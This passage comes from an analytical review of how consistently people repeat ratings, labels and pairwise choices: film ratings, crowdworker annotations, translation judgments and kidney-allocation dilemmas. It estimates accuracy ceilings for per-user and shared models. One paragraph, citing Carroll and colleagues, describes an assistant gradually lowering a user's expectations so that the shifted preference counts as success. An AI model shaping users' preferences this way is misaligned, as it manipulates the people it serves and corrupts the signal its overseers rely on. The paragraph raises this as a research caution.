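| The whole squared difference (Bellogín and colleagues) | 2.00 | 41% too high |

Two published formulas, applied to the same ratings, give barriers that differ by a factor of two. This matters because Said and Bellogín propose using the barrier as a test. They consider any improvement below it meaningless and likely to come from overfitting (fitting the noise in the data). The test will pass some overfitted models if the barrier is too low, and reject models that aren't overfitted if it is too high.

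The survey also biases the estimate in both directions. The first rating could date from any time before the survey, so a viewer whose taste has changed since then counts as noisy. Said and Bellogín treat such changes as noise for convenience. On the other hand, people may have skipped the films they barely remembered, which they would probably have rated least consistently.

### Predicting who is noisy

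Asking people to rate everything twice is expensive, and most rating datasets contain no repeats at all. Bellogín and colleagues looked for a way to identify noisy users from their ordinary ratings. Their idea was that someone with settled tastes should give similar ratings to similar films, so they group a user's ratings by some feature of the films, such as genre, and measure how spread out the ratings are within each group:

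coherence = −(sum over genres of the standard deviation of the user's ratings in that genre)

Because of the minus sign, a higher number means a more coherent user. In the paper's example, one user rates three action films 4, 4 and 3, two comedies 1 and 2, and two horror films 3 and 3, for a coherence of −1.28. Another user rates the same action films 5, 4 and 3, the comedies 1 and 5, and the horror films 2 and 5, for a coherence of −5.95. These standard deviations include the correction that the barrier estimate omits. A weighted version of the measure weights each genre by its share of the user's ratings.

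They then compared each Moviepilot participant's coherence with that participant's own barrier, estimated from the repeated ratings. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how users rank on the two measures, so multiplying every barrier by √2 would not change the result. A good measure of coherence should correlate negatively with the barrier.

| Predictor of a user's barrier | Correlation |
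|---|---|
| Weighted coherence, films grouped by emotion keywords | −0.455 |
| Weighted coherence, films grouped by intended audience | −0.432 |
| Weighted coherence, films grouped by genre | −0.398 |
| Spread of all the user's ratings, with no grouping | −0.432 |
| User's average rating | −0.104 |
| Number of ratings | −0.072 |

The best version accounts for about a fifth of the variation in users' ranks. This figure understates its usefulness because each user's barrier is poorly measured, from only about 20 pairs of ratings, so even a perfect predictor would not account for all the variation.

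But the row with no grouping undermines the explanation. The spread of a user's ratings, with no information about the films, works nearly as well as the best grouping and better than genre. A user who gives almost everything a 7 or an 8 has much less room to change a rating the second time than a user who ranges from 1 to 10. Coherence may therefore reflect how much of the scale people use more than how settled their tastes are.

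The same doubt applies to a second test, in which Bellogín and colleagues split users into a more coherent "easy" half and a less coherent "difficult" half. With the same training data, a standard recommender had an RMSE of 20.1 for easy Moviepilot users and 26.3 for difficult ones, on a version of the scale that runs to 100. On MovieLens, a public dataset with five-star ratings and no repeat ratings, the figures were 0.97 and 1.20. Ratings that vary less are easier to predict even without noise, since guessing the user's average is never far off. The lower errors therefore don't establish that easy users are less noisy, though they may well be.

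### Ranking systems near the barrier

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, object to treating the barrier as a single number, because even a perfect recommender's score would change if its users rated everything again. They therefore describe the barrier as a distribution of scores, centred on the barrier as Said and colleagues define it. If every rating has noise with standard deviation σ, the spread of the distribution over N ratings is about σ / √(2N), and it is larger if some ratings are much noisier than others.

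To measure the noise, Jasberg and Sizov recruited 67 people through a crowdworking site to watch trailers for films and television shows. Participants rated five trailers five times each on a five-star scale, with five other trailers mixed in to interfere with their memory of earlier ratings. In 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer, the rating changed at least once. From those 213, Jasberg and Sizov calculated a barrier of about 0.733 stars, with a variance of about 0.003. A perfect recommender tested on that many ratings would usually have an error between about 0.63 and 0.84 stars.

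That centre is probably too high because it excludes the 122 combinations in which people gave the same rating all five times, which are the best evidence of consistency. Including them lowers the barrier to about 0.58. The variance calculation also divides by five instead of the usual four, and correcting this raises the barrier back to about 0.65.

The companion paper, *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), uses the experiment to show that repeated ratings can change which recommender ranks first. It compares three simple recommenders, which predict the person's average rating for the trailer, their first rating of it, or three stars every time. The recommender that copied the first rating could come first or last, depending on the round. Its first place is not very informative, because in the opening round it was tested on the same ratings it had copied. In some rounds, however,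 guessing three stars for everything was more accurate than using the person's own first rating of the trailer.

Jasberg and Sizov go on to calculate the probability that a worse system scores better than a superior one:

chance of a wrong ranking = Φ(−gap between the average scores / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two systems' scores, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Using this approach, they conclude that systems whose artificial prediction noise differs by less than 15 percentage points can't be ranked without a considerable risk of error.

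The formula assumes that the two scores vary independently, as they would if each system had its own set of ratings. Researchers usually test both systems on the same ratings, which cancels much of the noise. If a viewer in a bad mood gives a film two stars instead of four, both systems look worse. The noise affects the comparison only to the extent that the systems' predictions differ.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, and two systems miss the expected ratings by 0.50 and 0.48 stars (root-mean-square), with predictions that differ from each other by 0.20 stars. The formula gives a 21% chance of ranking them wrongly on 2,000 ratings, but the chance is about 0.01% if both are tested on the same ratings. Comparing errors rating by rating therefore makes small differences between systems much easier to detect than Jasberg and Sizov suggest.

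Part of their objection still holds. They also found that a fixed difference in quality is harder to detect between good systems than between bad ones, because the errors are squared. Reducing a system's typical distance from the expected ratings from 0.6 to 0.5 stars lowers its average squared error by 0.11, whereas going from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.03. A team whose system is already close to the barrier therefore needs a larger test set to show the same improvement.

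Jasberg and Sizov also applied their noise measurements to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict the film ratings of Netflix customers. They estimated a barrier of 0.6687 for its 2.8 million test ratings, which is 0.188 below the winner's error of 0.8567. When they checked whether that gap was large enough, they mistakenly treated the barrier's standard deviation, 0.0007, as its variance. The gap has to exceed about 0.004, not 0.159, so it passes far more easily than they report. A more serious weakness is that they measured the noise from 67 people rating trailers. Still, Amatriain's figures give an even lower barrier, so the winner had probably not reached it. However, Netflix's data may not have contained enough information about what each customer would think of each film for anyone to close the gap.

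### What applies to pairwise choices

The same basic logic applies to pairwise comparisons, where testing a shared model and a per-user model on the same judgments also cancels much of the noise.

Star ratings have an advantage, however, because two ratings per film are enough to estimate the best possible squared error without bias, while two answers per pair give only a range for the accuracy ceiling. This works because the best possible squared error depends only on the average variance of the noise.

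Noise also affects measured gains differently for ratings and pairwise choices. With ratings, it adds the same amount to every model's average squared error, so on average it cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's. If a shared model misses expected ratings by 0.8 stars and a per-user model by 0.7, the difference in squared error is 0.15 however consistent the raters are. With pairwise choices, noise shrinks the measured gain.

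An analyst also cannot convert noise in stars directly into a retest rate. Suppose a viewer compares two films by how much they like each one at that moment, and each impression has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. The viewer will make the same choice twice about 86% of the time if the films' expected ratings are one star apart, but only about 64% of the time if they are half a star apart. Some rating noise also cancels out in a comparison, since a viewer in a harsh mood may mark both films down by a star and still prefer the same one.

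User coherence is even harder to transfer to choices between A and B, because it largely reflects how much of the rating scale a person uses, and such choices have no rating scale.

According to Bellogín and colleagues, Kluver and colleagues used repeated ratings to estimate how many bits of information each rating contains about a person's preferences. This approach suits both kinds of data. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Ruth is equally likely to favour either of two responses and picks her favourite 80% of the time, one choice carries about 0.28 bits of information about which response she favours. If she always picked her favourite, it would carry a full bit.

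## Crowdworkers who relabelled the same texts after two weeks

People who label text for language research usually pick from a short list, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", rather than rating on a scale as people do with films. A choice between two labels has the same form as a choice between responses A and B, so the formulas for the accuracy ceiling apply directly.

Few researchers ask their labellers the same question twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, in September 2022. Of more than 80,000 papers, they found 56 that reported retest agreement. That number is tiny, even though many of the other papers involve no human labelling and a keyword search can miss papers that use different terms. Fifteen of the 56 don't give enough detail to work out the time between rounds, and most of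 the rest repeated items within a single session. None considered that a labeller's inconsistency might be legitimate or informative.

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe self-reliability data as "completely missing" from the human judgments in existing benchmarks, although it is standard in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnostics. "Completely missing" is a little too strong, because organisers of machine-translation evaluations have measured self-reliability since at least 2007. A recent exception is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, in which 80 of the items given to the two annotators were hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the repeats (76%) and the other for 67 (84%).

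### The two-week experiment

Abercrombie and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants. All spoke English as a first language and had a perfect approval record on the site. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart. Each task had 50 items, which makes 3,200 repeated judgments. The people who came back were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out, so typical workers may be less consistent.

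In the offence task, workers decided whether a text was offensive. In the sentiment task, they marked it as positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression refers to something, as "it" does in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining".

| Task | Number of labels | Retest agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Per-user ceiling | Shared ceiling |
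|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 74–85% | 68–80% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 69–82% | 64–78% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 73–84% | 59–74% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 81–89% | 76–86% |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% | | |

The agreement rates come from the paper, and the ceilings follow from the formulas for two and three labels.

These rates come from difficult texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked ones on which the original labellers had disagreed. Both kinds of agreement would almost certainly be higher in a random sample, which would include more easy texts. The abstract of *Consistency is Key* reports inconsistent responses around 25% of the time without mentioning this selection, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for a general rate of human inconsistency. The group's earlier study of hate speech makes that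 mistake more likely, because it found very similar consistency (74.5%) over a comparable interval with workers from the same site.

The selection also helps explain the low chance-corrected scores. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.23 for the same worker at different times and only 0.04 for different workers. Without the easy items that everyone agrees on, little agreement remains beyond chance.

The 16 workers had similar retest rates, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5% with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Each rate comes from 200 repeated items, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points even if all the workers were equally consistent. The real differences between workers therefore have a standard deviation of only about three points. With a few dozen repeats per person, an analyst could not have reliably told the more consistent workers from the others.

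### What the offence task implies for a per-user model

Offence is the closest of the four tasks to a preference judgment, because it has two labels and depends partly on the reader's reaction. Its retest agreement of 74.4% puts the per-user ceiling between 74.4% and 84.9%. Its inter-rater agreement of 68.3% puts the shared ceiling between 68.3% and 80.2%. These ranges overlap, so the available gain from per-user modelling could be zero.

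For example, suppose that on every text, half the workers pick the more popular label about 98% of the time and the other half pick it about 63% of the time. This would produce both observed agreement rates, but because the workers differ only in how sure they are, a per-user model and a shared model can each reach about 80% accuracy.

The two rates are also consistent with a large gain. Suppose everyone always gives the same label to 37% of the texts. On the rest, the workers form two equal camps that lean toward opposite labels, and each worker picks their camp's label about 72% of the time. A perfect per-user model would then score about 82% and a perfect shared model about 68%, for a gain of 14 points, the largest the two rates allow (derived here).

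The available gain from modelling each worker separately, rather than using a shared model, could therefore be anywhere from zero to 14 points. Some gain would be guaranteed only if inter-rater agreement were below about 62%, given the same retest rate. If a model of each worker scored 80% on fresh labels, it would exceed the workers' own retest rate by more than five points, but a shared model might have done just as well.

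Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Agreement rates vary across texts with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so an average over 50 texts has a standard error of about two points. If the true retest rate were 70% instead of 74.4%, the highest possible per-user ceiling would be 82% instead of 85%.

None of the other tasks guarantees a gain either. Entailment comes closest, but its per-user ceiling could be as low as 73% and its shared ceiling as high as 74%. This is a little surprising, since researchers usually think of entailment as objective and offence as a matter of opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues expected the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, to be more subjective than the two linguistic ones, but their results did not follow that division.

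### The reliability–stability matrix

Abercrombie and colleagues' reliability–stability matrix sorts labelled data into four groups by the two agreement rates. It applies to single items as well as whole datasets, and the percentages show what share of the experiment's 200 items fell into each group.

| | High inter-rater agreement | Low inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High retest agreement** | Straightforward (40%) | Real differences of perspective (14.5%) |
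| **Low retest agreement** | Systematic errors or changed values (9%) | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality work (36.5%) |

The idea is sensible, because carelessness is a poor explanation for disagreement between people who each give the same answer two weeks later. But we can safely infer real differences of perspective only when the gap between the two rates is large. As the offence task shows, differences in certainty alone can produce a smaller gap, so the 14.5% does not estimate how often the workers had different tastes.

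The group for systematic errors is also hard to interpret. If each worker's choice probabilities stay the same between rounds, expected retest agreement on an item can't be lower than expected inter-rater agreement. An item can still be in this group by chance, because the cut-off for "high" is stricter for retest agreement than for inter-rater agreement, or because most workers changed their minds in the same direction. Abercrombie and colleagues had this last case in mind when they mentioned changed values, and they give the #MeToo movement as an example of an event that might cause such a shift.

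Chance probably moved many items between groups. Each item's retest rate is based on just 16 workers, so its standard error is about 11 points, which is large compared with the 16-point standard deviation of the observed rates across items.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested the matrix by asking two postdoctoral researchers to read the items and mark each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, the three categories should have had different patterns of agreement. The patterns did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate their theory.

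However, the test was not very informative, because the two experts often disagreed about which category an item belonged to. Before they discussed their differences, their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. With categories this unreliable, even a correct theory might have failed the test. The matrix remains a reasonable but unproven way to interpret the two rates, and calculating the possible gain directly is safer than inferring it from a quadrant.

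### Longer gaps between judgments

Abercrombie and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly because two earlier studies had found that people become less consistent as the interval grows. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) had annotators link Chinese characters to the English words that translate them. The researchers compared an annotator's links with the same annotator's earlier ones using an F-score, which is 100% when the two sets are identical and falls when either contains links the other lacks.

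| Interval | F-score |
|---|---|
| One week | 98.15% |
| Two weeks | 97.07% |
| One month | 94.51% |

The scores are high because the annotators followed detailed rules, but the shortfall from 100% still roughly tripled between one week and one month.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found a similar decline over a much shorter period. Crowdworkers rated how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, and they rated 180 of these terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, and the average difference in those cases was 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer gaps.

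People may become less consistent over time because they forget their first answers or because their views change. Neither study separates these explanations, so neither shows which interval is best for estimating a ceiling.

Working conditions can also change over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that kappa between different annotators was 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart than for tweets they labelled within the same minute. Forgetting can't explain this, since the annotators were never repeating their own answers. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when academic pressure led annotators to spread the work over more days, so the gap may not have caused the drop. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result might have a similar explanation if the workers who returned after several days were less careful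 than those who continued straight away.

Some changes in a rater's labels are improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled the same texts again after a long stretch of similar work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, compared with about 0.32 between annotators. According to the paper, perfect self-agreement would have meant that nobody had learned anything. Agreement among the expert annotators rose slightly after the work, from 0.383 to 0.405, which is weak evidence of learning.

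Changes in a rater's labels can also follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels from a set of seven. The sequences of labels were similar but started one step apart, so a model that accounted for the shift could have predicted many of the changes. We can't tell from one expert how common such patterns are.

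### Repeated comparisons in machine translation

More than half of the 56 papers in the review concern machine translation, where researchers have collected repeated pairwise judgments for years. For an annual machine-translation workshop in 2007, judges ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into pairs and recorded whether A was better, B was better or the two tied. Each judge repeated 10% of the items. Judges also ranked translations of short phrases, and scored whole sentences on five-point scales for fluency and for how much of the meaning the translation kept.

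| How the organisers obtained each comparison | Same judge agrees | Different judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two fluency scores | 69.0% | 52.0% |
| Comparing two meaning scores | 69.6% | 53.8% |
| Ranking whole sentences | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| Ranking short phrases | 82.5% | 69.3% |

Judges were more consistent when they compared translations directly than when the organisers inferred a preference from two separate scores. They were also faster, taking about 20 seconds per sentence to rank and 26 to score. The organisers dropped the scales the following year. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's main experiment, asking people to pick the most and least positive of four terms also gave more reproducible group rankings than asking them to rate each term. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) still considered translation judges' self-agreement low, even when the judges saw exactly the same pair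 twice.

Agreement depends on which translations raters compare. In the 2011 workshop, some comparisons included a human translation, which was usually much better than the machine's. Leaving out these easy comparisons reduced retest agreement from 72.2% to 68.5% and inter-rater agreement from 60.1% to 56.1%.

In 2013 the organisers used both researchers and crowdworkers as judges, and the researchers had higher retest kappas for eight of the ten translation directions. The difference was largest for English to Czech, where the kappa was 0.55 for researchers and 0.24 for crowdworkers.

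Unlike Abercrombie's data, the 2007 sentence rankings seem to guarantee that a per-user model could beat a shared one. With three possible results, retest agreement of 74.9% puts the per-user ceiling between 75% and 86%, while inter-rater agreement of 58.2% puts the shared ceiling between 58% and 74%. The ranges don't overlap, but they are less than one point apart. If judges had remembered and repeated just one answer in 25, the true retest rate would be low enough for the ranges to overlap, removing the guarantee. The 2011 figures without human translations give no guarantee, because the lowest possible per-user ceiling, 68.5%, is below the highest possible shared ceiling, 72%.

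## Kidney-allocation choices repeated over days and weeks

Most labelling studies repeat items either within one session or weeks apart, and neither schedule alone can distinguish a slip from a change of mind. Two studies of moral choices come closer to doing so. Both asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, then asked about the same patients again on other days.

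In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked fewer than 50 people at a time kidney-allocation questions on ten occasions over two weeks, reordering the patients and the facts about them. On controversial scenarios, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, with a spread of 14–15 points. Such a large spread relative to the average suggests that many people hardly ever changed their answers while a few changed them often. Changes were more common when people took longer to answer and found the decision harder.

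### Six scenarios, shown up to ten times

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues ran a larger study with up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Each patient had eight listed facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' left-right positions randomized each time. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart.

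Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and only 132 in all five. As with Abercrombie's crowdworkers, those who stayed may be unusually consistent.

In the two easiest repeated scenarios, seven of the eight facts favoured one patient. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each. One of these scenarios compared a patient who had more dependents and more years of life to gain with one who had waited longer and had no criminal record. In the remaining two scenarios, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were equal. People were most consistent on the easiest scenarios, where the patients differed on all eight facts, and less consistent where only four facts differed. Conflict between the facts therefore seems to affect consistency more than the number of differences does.

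Keswani and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a scenario that favored the patient they chose more often. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers favored the other patient, depending on the scenario. These figures are not directly comparable with the 32% reversal rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because they count departures from a person's usual choice rather than disagreements between two answers. An average departure rate of 6% corresponds to a reversal rate between 6% and 11%, and an average departure rate of 20% corresponds to a reversal rate between 20% and 32% (both derived here).

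Subtracting the departure rate from 100% gives a rough ceiling of 80–94% for a model that makes one fixed prediction per scenario. That is probably too high, because the same answers are used to identify a person's usual choice and to measure how often they make it. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would appear 66% stable on average. The ceiling also applies only to these six scenarios, which the researchers picked to cover a wide range of agreement between people. They generated the other comparisons by drawing each patient's facts at random.

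People's choices were less stable when they found a scenario difficult, weighed more facts, or answered more slowly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. It could still act as noise that limits measured accuracy, because people who are nearly indifferent between the options in hard cases would also reverse their choices more often.

### Evidence of drift

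To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then measured how often a person's models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12, which accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation in ranks).

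Two models fitted to 60 noisy choices each will disagree somewhat even if the person never changes, but that disagreement has no obvious reason to grow with time. The decline in agreement is therefore better evidence of change than the amount of disagreement is. The models may also have the wrong form. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, ten of whom used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum of facts cannot express. One, for instance, considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether the patient has one child or two. The weights fitted to such a person's choices could shift between sessions just because the comparisons were different.

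Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both kinds of stability. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely increasingly on the fact they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave each fact, and their measured shift rose strongly from session to session (r = 0.74). But that measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it cannot fall. Errors in fitting the models would make it rise even for someone whose priorities stayed the same.

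The instability affected prediction. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, made errors 16 percentage points more often for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. The difference was five points for a version of GPT-2, an older language model, trained on everyone's choices together. The individual models made fewer errors than GPT-2 in every group, so these differences imply that their advantage was 11 points larger for the doubly stable group than for the doubly unstable one. This would be expected if noise shrinks a measured gain, but stable people may also have followed simpler rules that were easier to learn. The advantage can't be attributed to personalisation alone, because the individual and shared models differed in design and amount of training data.

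The researchers also trained each person's network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the doubly unstable group, errors became significantly more common over time when the networks were trained on the first, third or fourth session. If the fits use natural logarithms, the error curve after training on the first session rises by about four points between the 10th and 240th later choice for this group, and by about two points for the doubly stable group. After training on the second session, the curve rises faster for the doubly stable group.

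Rising error could mean that people changed their minds, or that they got tired of the survey and answered less carefully. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones would help to distinguish these explanations. If people's views drifted, the model should do worse on the first session than on the fourth. If they only became careless, it should do better on the first.

### Two answers within a session, and two between sessions

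People are similarly inconsistent when they choose repeatedly between gambles. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) puts average consistency in such choices at about 75–85%. Psychologists who study these choices have a method for separating noise from changes in preference. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) recommend showing each choice at least twice per session, mixed in with many similar ones. Their model assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed during a short session but may change between sessions, so any reversal within a session counts as error. They also report that people reverse fewer choices between sessions that are close together than between sessions far apart, which suggests that preferences drift gradually.

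If each answer has the same chance e of differing from the true preference, the reversal rate within a session is 2e(1 − e). *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) illustrates this with two imaginary people, Jane and Joe. In each of 20 blocks of trials, they face two versions of a choice in which one gamble is plainly better.

| | Jane | Joe |
|---|---|---|
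| Chose the worse gamble | 13 of 40 times | 12 of 40 times |
| Gave conflicting answers within a block | 9 of 20 blocks | 4 of 20 blocks |
| Estimated error rate (e) | 34% | 11% |
| Estimated share of blocks in which the worse gamble was truly preferred | 0% | 24% |

Jane and Joe would have nearly the same stability by Keswani's measure, 68% and 70%. But errors can account for all of Jane's bad choices, whereas Joe seems to have preferred the worse gamble in about a quarter of the blocks, perhaps before he learned to spot it. Always predicting the better gamble would match about 70% of Joe's answers, while a model given his preference in each block could match 89%. That information wouldn't improve predictions for Jane, because her preference never changed.

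The kidney study has the repeats needed for this analysis, since every repeated scenario appeared twice per session. But its stability measure pools the answers from all sessions, which mixes disagreement within a session with disagreement between sessions. Keswani and colleagues have made the data public, so other researchers could separate the two.

The separation can greatly change the ceiling. Suppose Ruth judged many pairs of patients twice last week and judges them all twice again this week. Within a week she has a definite view on every pair, but each answer has a 10% chance of contradicting it. Between the weeks, her view changes on 20% of the pairs.

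Two of her answers from the same week agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Answers from different weeks agree with probability 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.69. (When her view has changed, the answers agree only if exactly one of them is a slip.) The usual formulas turn these agreement rates into two different ceilings:

| Answers compared | Agreement | Range for the ceiling | Best accuracy on this week's labels |
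|---|---|---|---|
| Same week | 82% | 82–90% | 90%, for a model that knows this week's views |
| Different weeks | 69% | 69–81% | 74%, for a model that knows only last week's views |

A model trained on some of this week's choices and tested on others could score 85%, above the highest cross-week ceiling of 81%. An analyst who had only the cross-week retest rate might suspect a leak of test data, although a model can score this high without one. The opposite mistake is to apply the same-week ceiling to a model trained last week. If that model scores 73% on this week's labels, it appears to be 17 points below its limit, but it could improve by only one point without newer information about Ruth.

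The choice of ceiling also affects how much a per-user model can improve on a shared one. If the best shared model matches 70% of Ruth's choices this week, a per-user model with current information could add up to 20 points, but one that relies on her views from last week could add only four.

When slips are equally likely on every pair, the two agreement rates also reveal how often Ruth's views changed:

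share of views changed = ½ × [1 − (2 × agreement between sessions − 1) / (2 × agreement within a session − 1)]

With the unrounded cross-week agreement of 0.692, the formula gives ½ × (1 − 0.384 / 0.64) = 0.20, as it should. If people mostly change their minds about close calls, where they also make errors more often, the formula will understate the change (both results derived here).

Memory causes the opposite error. If Ruth's views never change, but remembering some of her answers raises her self-agreement within a session from 68% to 76%, the formula gives a false estimate that she changed her mind on 15% of the pairs. Shuffling the facts and swapping the patients' positions, as both kidney studies did, makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

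Disagreement between sessions can also come from a mood that lasts a whole session. If Ruth is in a harsh mood on Monday and penalises every patient with a criminal record, her two answers that day will agree and look like a settled view, but the mood will have passed by Wednesday. This is still occasion noise, but repeats within a session cannot detect it. Three or more sessions can help distinguish such moods from lasting changes, because lasting changes accumulate and make distant sessions agree less than neighbouring ones, while unrelated moods affect near and distant sessions alike.

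People might also change their minds during a session, though the gambling model assumes they don't. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* tests the method on simulated data, some of which violates this assumption, and reports that the analysis is robust to certain violations. But each simulated dataset had 10,000 sessions, while the kidney study has at most five per person.

### Which judgment should a system follow?

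Even if an analyst could identify every real change of mind, an AI system would still need a rule for which judgment to follow. Keswani and colleagues consider using the earlier preference, the later one, some combination, or neither, and argue that the choice depends on why the person changed their mind.

One reason to follow the later judgment is that people may learn what they want by choosing. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) examines people who chose repeatedly from the same sets of risky options without feedback. By the fifth time, the vast majority made at most one choice that counted as a mistake under the paper's looser test of rationality. This result supports some experimental economists' practice of discarding early choices. In the kidney study, people who came to rely on fewer facts may also have been working out what mattered to them.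 A user who now thinks her earlier choice was wrong also has good reason to object if an assistant keeps acting on it.

But consistency can also come from taking shortcuts. A tired participant who looks only at years on the waiting list will be very consistent while ignoring facts she would normally care about. *Convergence to Utility Maximization* warns that too many repetitions can cause fatigue and inaccurate answers. In that case, the earlier choices, made when people were considering everything on the screen, are the better guide to their preferences.

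Later preferences also call for caution because AI systems may influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that assuming fixed preferences can undermine existing alignment methods, partly because interactions with AI may change what people want. If an assistant that gives short answers gradually lowers its user's expectations, a system that always follows her latest choices will count that change as success. This is a reason to check what caused a change, but it doesn't justify keeping the old preference forever.

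A third view favours whichever judgment the person has thought through most carefully. In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a fact was relevant while explaining their reasons. One first said a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. The interview study suggests adding short discussions to surveys, since a list of choices doesn't record this reasoning.

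It is hard to tell which of a person's judgments is the most considered. Time spent thinking is a poor guide, because slower answers were less stable in both kidney studies. People may answer more slowly when they are most torn. A discussion can create a new preference as well as reveal an old one, and a different interviewer might have led the same person to a different judgment.

People's own accounts don't settle the matter either. At the end of the 2025 kidney study, participants rated how much each fact had influenced them. The ratings of the people with the most stable choices matched those choices least well, apparently because they listed more facts than they used. It is unclear whether a system should follow their stated principles or their very predictable behaviour. (The mismatch did not differ significantly between groups when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy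 in words.)

Sometimes neither judgment is a good guide, because the person is torn and the survey requires a choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates people with several competing priorities who must pick one option even when they are conflicted or indifferent. A learner that took their answers at face value misjudged the weights of their priorities by 14–24% of the largest possible error. One type of simulated person settled every conflict by following their most important priority that favoured one option over the other. Such a person would never reverse a choice, so even perfect retest agreement doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what someone values. Letting people say that they are undecided would at least record the conflict.

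Training methods already differ in whether they treat a changed choice as an error or a change of mind. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each recorded preference is to have been flipped and reduces the effect of flips on training. That makes sense if Ruth misread a patient's details, but it could also suppress a change she made after careful thought. Keswani and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to recent choices, which would reflect her change of mind but also her fatigue. They conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too. This seems right, because the same sequence of answers can come from reflection or from boredom.

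Researchers also favor some of a user's judgments over others when they choose which labels to hold out. Testing on each user's final session favors models that predict later judgments, while testing on answers given after a discussion favors models that predict considered ones. In Ruth's case, a model of this week's views scores 90% on this week's labels and 74% on last week's. A model of last week's views scores 74% on this week's labels and 90% on last week's.

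## Repeated ratings in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Unlike the kidney researchers, people who collect ratings of AI systems rarely repeat questions on purpose, but their raters sometimes judge the same text twice by accident, or judge two very similar texts. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for such cases and found people whose scores for the same text differed by as much as 90 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the labels used to train AI systems do not record stable preferences.

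If they are right, the accuracy ceiling for per-user models could be low, but we can't tell how low from their figures, which do not measure retest agreement.

### The two datasets

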